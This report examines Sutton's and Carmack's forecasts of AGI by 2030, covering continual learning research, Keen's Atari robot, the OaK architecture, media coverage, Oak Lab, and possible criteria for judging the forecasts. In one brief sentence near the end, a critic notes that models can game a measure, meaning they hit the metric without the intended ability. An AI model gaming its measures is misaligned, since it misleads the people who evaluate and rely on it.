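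Dohare and colleagues did not test an LLM, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, although even the largest lost some. The experiments also did not test a cure for forgetting. The CIFAR-100 networks kept training on the old classes so that the researchers could study plasticity separately from forgetting. Sutton's confidence about forgetting therefore depends mainly on the step-size work.

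The two problems may share a cause. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) connects both to a collapse in the variety of a network's internal features. If this is right, a method that preserves variety might also reduce forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that he hoped to combine learned step sizes with continual backpropagation "in the next couple years", so the algorithm he most wanted did not yet exist.

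### Keen's Atari robot

Carmack approached real-time learning from the hardware side. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarizes a talk he gave at an Edmonton conference, where he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console. A camera films the screen and a robotic joystick makes the moves. He thought AI research had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the game pauses while the agent computes.

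A game on a real console keeps running while the agent decides what to do. The console draws about 60 frames a second, so if the camera, the network and the joystick together took a tenth of a second, six frames would pass before a decision reached the game. The agent would have to act on where the ball was going to be. It would also see the result late, which makes it harder to learn which movement earned the points. Any time spent on learning could also delay the next move. Sutton and colleagues had anticipated this trade-off in the plan, writing that "sometimes it is better to act fast than to act well".

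The robot was also a change in approach for Carmack, who in 2022 had preferred simulated worlds to real hardware. Amii's summary shows which problem Keen was working on, but it gives no scores or measurement of the delay, so it doesn't show how much progress the company had made.

### OaK and the missing parts

Oak was step 11 of the Alberta Plan, and Sutton has since made it the centre of his work under the name OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features: every component learns continually, every learned weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions. The first two come from the early steps of the plan, so OaK depends on continual deep learning from the start.

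The agent builds an abstraction in five stages. It constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where that feature is strong, and learns an option, which is a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model of where the option leads and plans with it. Travelling from California to Edmonton is one such abstraction. A traveller can decide whether to go by thinking about the flight as a whole, without imagining each muscle movement on the way to the airport.

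The plan's version of step 10 already included everything except constructing features, which it left to earlier steps. Step 11 added a selection process in which the agent discards any model that never proves useful in planning, along with its option and subtask, and tries another feature. Nobody has to tell the agent which abstractions to learn, and Sutton thinks nobody could, because the right ones depend on its environment.

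Nobody can yet implement OaK, as Sutton said in Shanghai. The missing parts include continual deep learning and the ability to learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of the second, though he allowed that someone could probably find an odd exception. DeepMind's MuZero is a substantial exception, since it learned a model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself holds up better.

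In 2022 Sutton and his colleagues considered perception the least understood part of the agent, because nobody knew how it should learn to summarize the agent's experience in the way that best serves the other parts. They also said it was unclear how to plan effectively in general, and they expected the last steps of the Alberta Plan to change a good deal as they got closer to them.

If Sutton and Javed have continual deep learning working by about 2028, as they hope, they will have roughly two years to add the rest before 2030. Work on the later steps can go on in the meantime, as planned. But Sutton thinks step 2 unlocks everything else, which suggests that much of the work on a complete agent would have to fit into those two years.

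## How the forecasts were received and what would settle them

### From a prototype to "fully realized" AGI

Sutton and Carmack said they would try to build a prototype, but several outlets reported a date for AGI itself. Taproot Edmonton's headline said they would "create artificial general intelligence by 2030", though the article quoted the phrase "genuine AI prototype". Thubron described AGI as able to learn, reason and accomplish any task, then wrote that Carmack believed such a technology would be shown off around 2030. TweakTown went furthest, writing in its headline that Carmack "reckons" we'll see AGI "fully realized in 2030".

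That headline presented an aim as an expectation and an early working system as a finished one. The article quoted Carmack only as expecting "something really big and important". It supported the date with a forecast from a think tank, Sustensis, that relied partly on usable quantum computers arriving within two or three years. Neither Carmack nor Sutton mentioned quantum computers in the remarks TweakTown quoted.

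Other outlets were more careful. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* kept the phrase "AGI signs of life". Mashdigi's *The father of Doom joins hands with the father of reinforcement learning* reported a plan to demonstrate by 2030 that AGI is feasible, a fair paraphrase of Carmack's goal for the prototype.

Thubron reported that Sutton did not think AGI was feasible with current techniques, while TweakTown reported that he did. Thubron is probably right, since even TweakTown quotes Carmack as saying that there are "fundamental research questions that need to be answered". Both reports may come from the same remark. Sutton tied his dates to the falling price of computing, so he could have said that the hardware was nearly good enough but the algorithms were not, and "current tech" could mean either. Only the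 recording of the event would settle his exact words.

### Reactions to the Atari robot

The technical criticism came later, when Carmack presented Keen's Atari-playing robot at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in May 2025. The response in Notes by Lex was enthusiastic, although Atari looked like a solved problem. DeepMind had reached human level on some of the games in 2013 and on nearly all of them in 2020 with its Agent57 system, but those programs played in simulation. As a "reality check" for anyone who thinks AGI with a body is close, Carmack proposed asking a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

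The user tosh linked to the slides and notes in *John Carmack talk at Upper Bound 2025*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News that drew more than 250 comments. One commenter, citing Sutton's bitter lesson, suggested dropping the project's real-time requirement and working on efficient learning first, because some abilities may need more computing power than any machine can use in real time. That would remove the problem Carmack most wanted to study, which is how an agent acts in a world that doesn't wait for it. But the commenter had a point, because a team that works on speed and efficiency together will find it harder to tell which of them caused a failure.

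Another objection was that reinforcement learners struggle when rewards are rare. Suppose a game has a locked door and a key, and gives no points for carrying the key towards the door. A reinforcement learner has to stumble on the whole sequence by chance. The commenter argued that a huge collection of text probably contains a situation in which the key is one step from the door, so a model trained on it starts with some idea of what to try. Sutton's OaK architecture is meant to deal with this by instead having the agent set itself subtasks, such as reaching the key. The commenter has the stronger argument until someone builds OaK, because pretrained models already exist and work.

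Some comments were harsher. One person found it painful to watch Carmack "rediscover" things the commenter had learned in a reinforcement learning course ten years earlier. Another noted that comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, had worked for years on compressed camera images and delay. Admirers replied that Carmack had documented his mistakes in the detail an engineer would want from a colleague. One of them shared his doubt that LLMs lead all the way to AGI. Most of these opinions are anonymous, and they concern the research more than the 2030 date.

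### Sutton's departure

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that the new company shared Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from run-time experience, but differed in method. He called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed "fundamentally new ideas".

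The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reported that Sutton also praised Carmack and called Oak Lab's direction "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". In the same announcement, he asked for a thorough reworking of deep learning, which is hard to reconcile with "slightly". He may have been being polite, or he may have meant that the two companies differed over where to start. Carmack was testing reinforcement learning on real hardware, while Sutton wanted better learning algorithms first.

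The lab's first research post fits that explanation. It extends IDBD, Sutton's 1992 method for learning step sizes, to neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all the network's parameters in response to each error, so it fits noise along with the real pattern. The new version, NetworkIDBD, learns to assign credit only to predictive signals. The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests it found the pattern where the standard method failed. The work covers the early steps of the Alberta Plan, which Sutton and his colleagues published four years earlier.

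Javed told Sequoia Capital that working outside the large laboratories makes sense because a new kind of algorithm will perform worse than the old kind before it performs better, and a company locked into a product can't accept that. This is a good reason not to join Google, but it doesn't explain leaving Keen, which had put learning ahead of product development from the start. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places Oak Lab in Toronto. Javed plans to keep the lab small, growing slowly to "a handful or two or three", because new employees have to share the founders' view and few people do.

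None of BetaKit, The Next Web and The Decoder reports a response from Carmack or mentions the 2030 target. If Keen still had the six people that Notes by Lex counted in 2025, it lost a third of its staff in the departures. Those who left included the person whose research plan Keen had announced as its own direction.

### Three resolution criteria

Neither Sutton nor Carmack set a rule in advance for deciding whether the forecasts came true. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. It concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Any threshold is therefore partly arbitrary, but it is still useful to choose one before the results are in.

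The criteria below are proposals, with the end of 2030 as the deadline.

| Event | What would settle it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs-of-life prototype | One system learns ten unfamiliar video games in real time, from play and an ordinary person's teaching, with no more practice than a young child needs, and still plays them a month later | Not shown, though parts look achievable |
| Understanding intelligence | A published theory lets an independent team build a learning agent and predict what it will and won't learn, and most researchers in a survey accept the theory | Not met |
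| Human-level AI (Sutton's sense) | The understanding criterion holds, and a system built on that theory does a random sample of 50 ordinary jobs as well as typical employees for six months, learning as it goes | Not met |

The first criterion combines Carmack's joystick challenge with his picture of a teachable toddler. The limit on practice also follows from his views. He has pointed out that a one-year-old is recognisably intelligent after seeing at most about a billion frames, which is a year of life at 30 frames a second. The criterion doesn't mention weights, because Carmack described what the system should be able to do and not where it should store what it learns, so a system that kept good notes could pass.

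OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an LLM-based system, comes closest in some respects. ARC Prize, which tests how efficiently AI learns, tried it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC-AGI-3 is much more like learning a new game than a bar exam is, but its environments wait for each move, and it doesn't test what the system remembers a month later. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

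The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is also relevant to Sutton's argument. A system does much worse when its reasoning is not kept between moves, so memory clearly matters. But OpenAI closed the gap by preserving Astra's reasoning, without changing its weights.

Even if a system passed, whether it met each forecast would depend on who built it. Carmack's 60% was for a prototype from anyone, so a system from any laboratory would count, but the announced target was for the partners' own work at Keen. An Oak Lab prototype would therefore fulfil Sutton's ambition without meeting Keen's target. A survey would also be needed to determine whether a system met Carmack's stricter description, a being that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious.

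Understanding is the hardest of the three to settle on time because a correct theory may take years to win acceptance. A fair rule therefore has to count a theory published before the deadline but accepted later. It is easier to say that the event had not happened by December 2026, because the field cannot agree on how to test for general intelligence and does not yet have an explanation of it that most of its members accept.

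For the third criterion, employment is a better measure than examinations because a job requires learning as one works. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test years ago, and it also matches Carmack's idea of a universal remote worker. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Those results are impressive, but they measure performance on single tasks rather than six months of satisfactory work. Patel (2026) described this gap in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, saying that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

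Some people think AGI already exists. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same model, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a threshold. Their statements can't replace a test, because both men have a commercial interest in the claim: Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model.

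### Shorter forecasts from other people

By late 2026, the 10% chance Sutton reportedly gave to understanding intelligence by 2030 looked low compared with several prominent people's expectations for AGI. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years of October. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines Minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can.

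Neither Hassabis's nor Legg's forecast strictly contradicts Sutton's number, since DeepMind could build Legg's agent in 2027 without anyone understanding why it worked. They do disagree about engineering. Hassabis and Legg think machines with human abilities are close, while Sutton thinks the main learning algorithm is still missing. Legg's forecast will be the first that can be judged, in January 2028.

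Dwarkesh Patel, who argued with Sutton about LLMs in 2025, has since changed his own timeline. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

He starts with mathematics, where AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers. He thinks AI research suits such a system even better, because laboratories mainly want to know whether a training recipe works and care less about the theory behind it. Once AI matches the best human researchers, which he expects within a couple of years, it could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That work would produce the general abilities that models now lack.

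He has some evidence for the first stages. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The last stage is less secure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered that good measures exist, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters a new video game. Sutton would reject the first, since he thinks predicting what people write is the wrong goal. The second is close to what Carmack asked of a humanoid robot, so both sides could accept a similar test.

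### Whether AGI is arriving by a route Sutton rejected

LLM-based systems now do work that very few people can do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. Patel wrote in November that the problem had been solved in 88 hours, and he counted hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

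These results conflict with an argument Sutton made in June 2026. The Decoder reports that he said generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. That is wrong about what these systems achieve in mathematics. He could answer that a proof checker or a reward does the evaluating, but developers already combine these with LLMs, so we can infer little about the systems people use from a limit on pure imitation.

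Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that nobody could claim "PhD-level experience and expertise" for something that no longer learns. This may still be true of the experience a person gains from years in one job, but it has turned out to be wrong about expertise in proving theorems.

There is a good case that the route Sutton rejected is producing parts of general intelligence, but a weaker case that it is producing the whole. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. He says current models are worse than people at almost everything because they lack basic learning abilities, which is very close to Sutton's own diagnosis. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

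Sutton's definition leaves open how the beings it describes store what they learn, so it doesn't exclude a system whose weights stay fixed in use. A defender of Sutton might argue that it does, and that none of this therefore counts. But the claim that fixed weights will hold a system back is a prediction that could turn out to be false. Adding a requirement for changing weights to the definition now would protect the forecast from the evidence.

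Today's models fall short of the definition mainly because they can't yet do most ordinary jobs and their developers can't explain their intelligence in the way Sutton requires. If Patel is right, models could do most ordinary jobs before 2030, perhaps because AI systems with fixed weights, working as researchers, discover how to make their successors learn continually. In that case Sutton's diagnosis would have been correct, but the outcome to which he reportedly gave a 10% chance would still require a person to understand the algorithm those systems had found.
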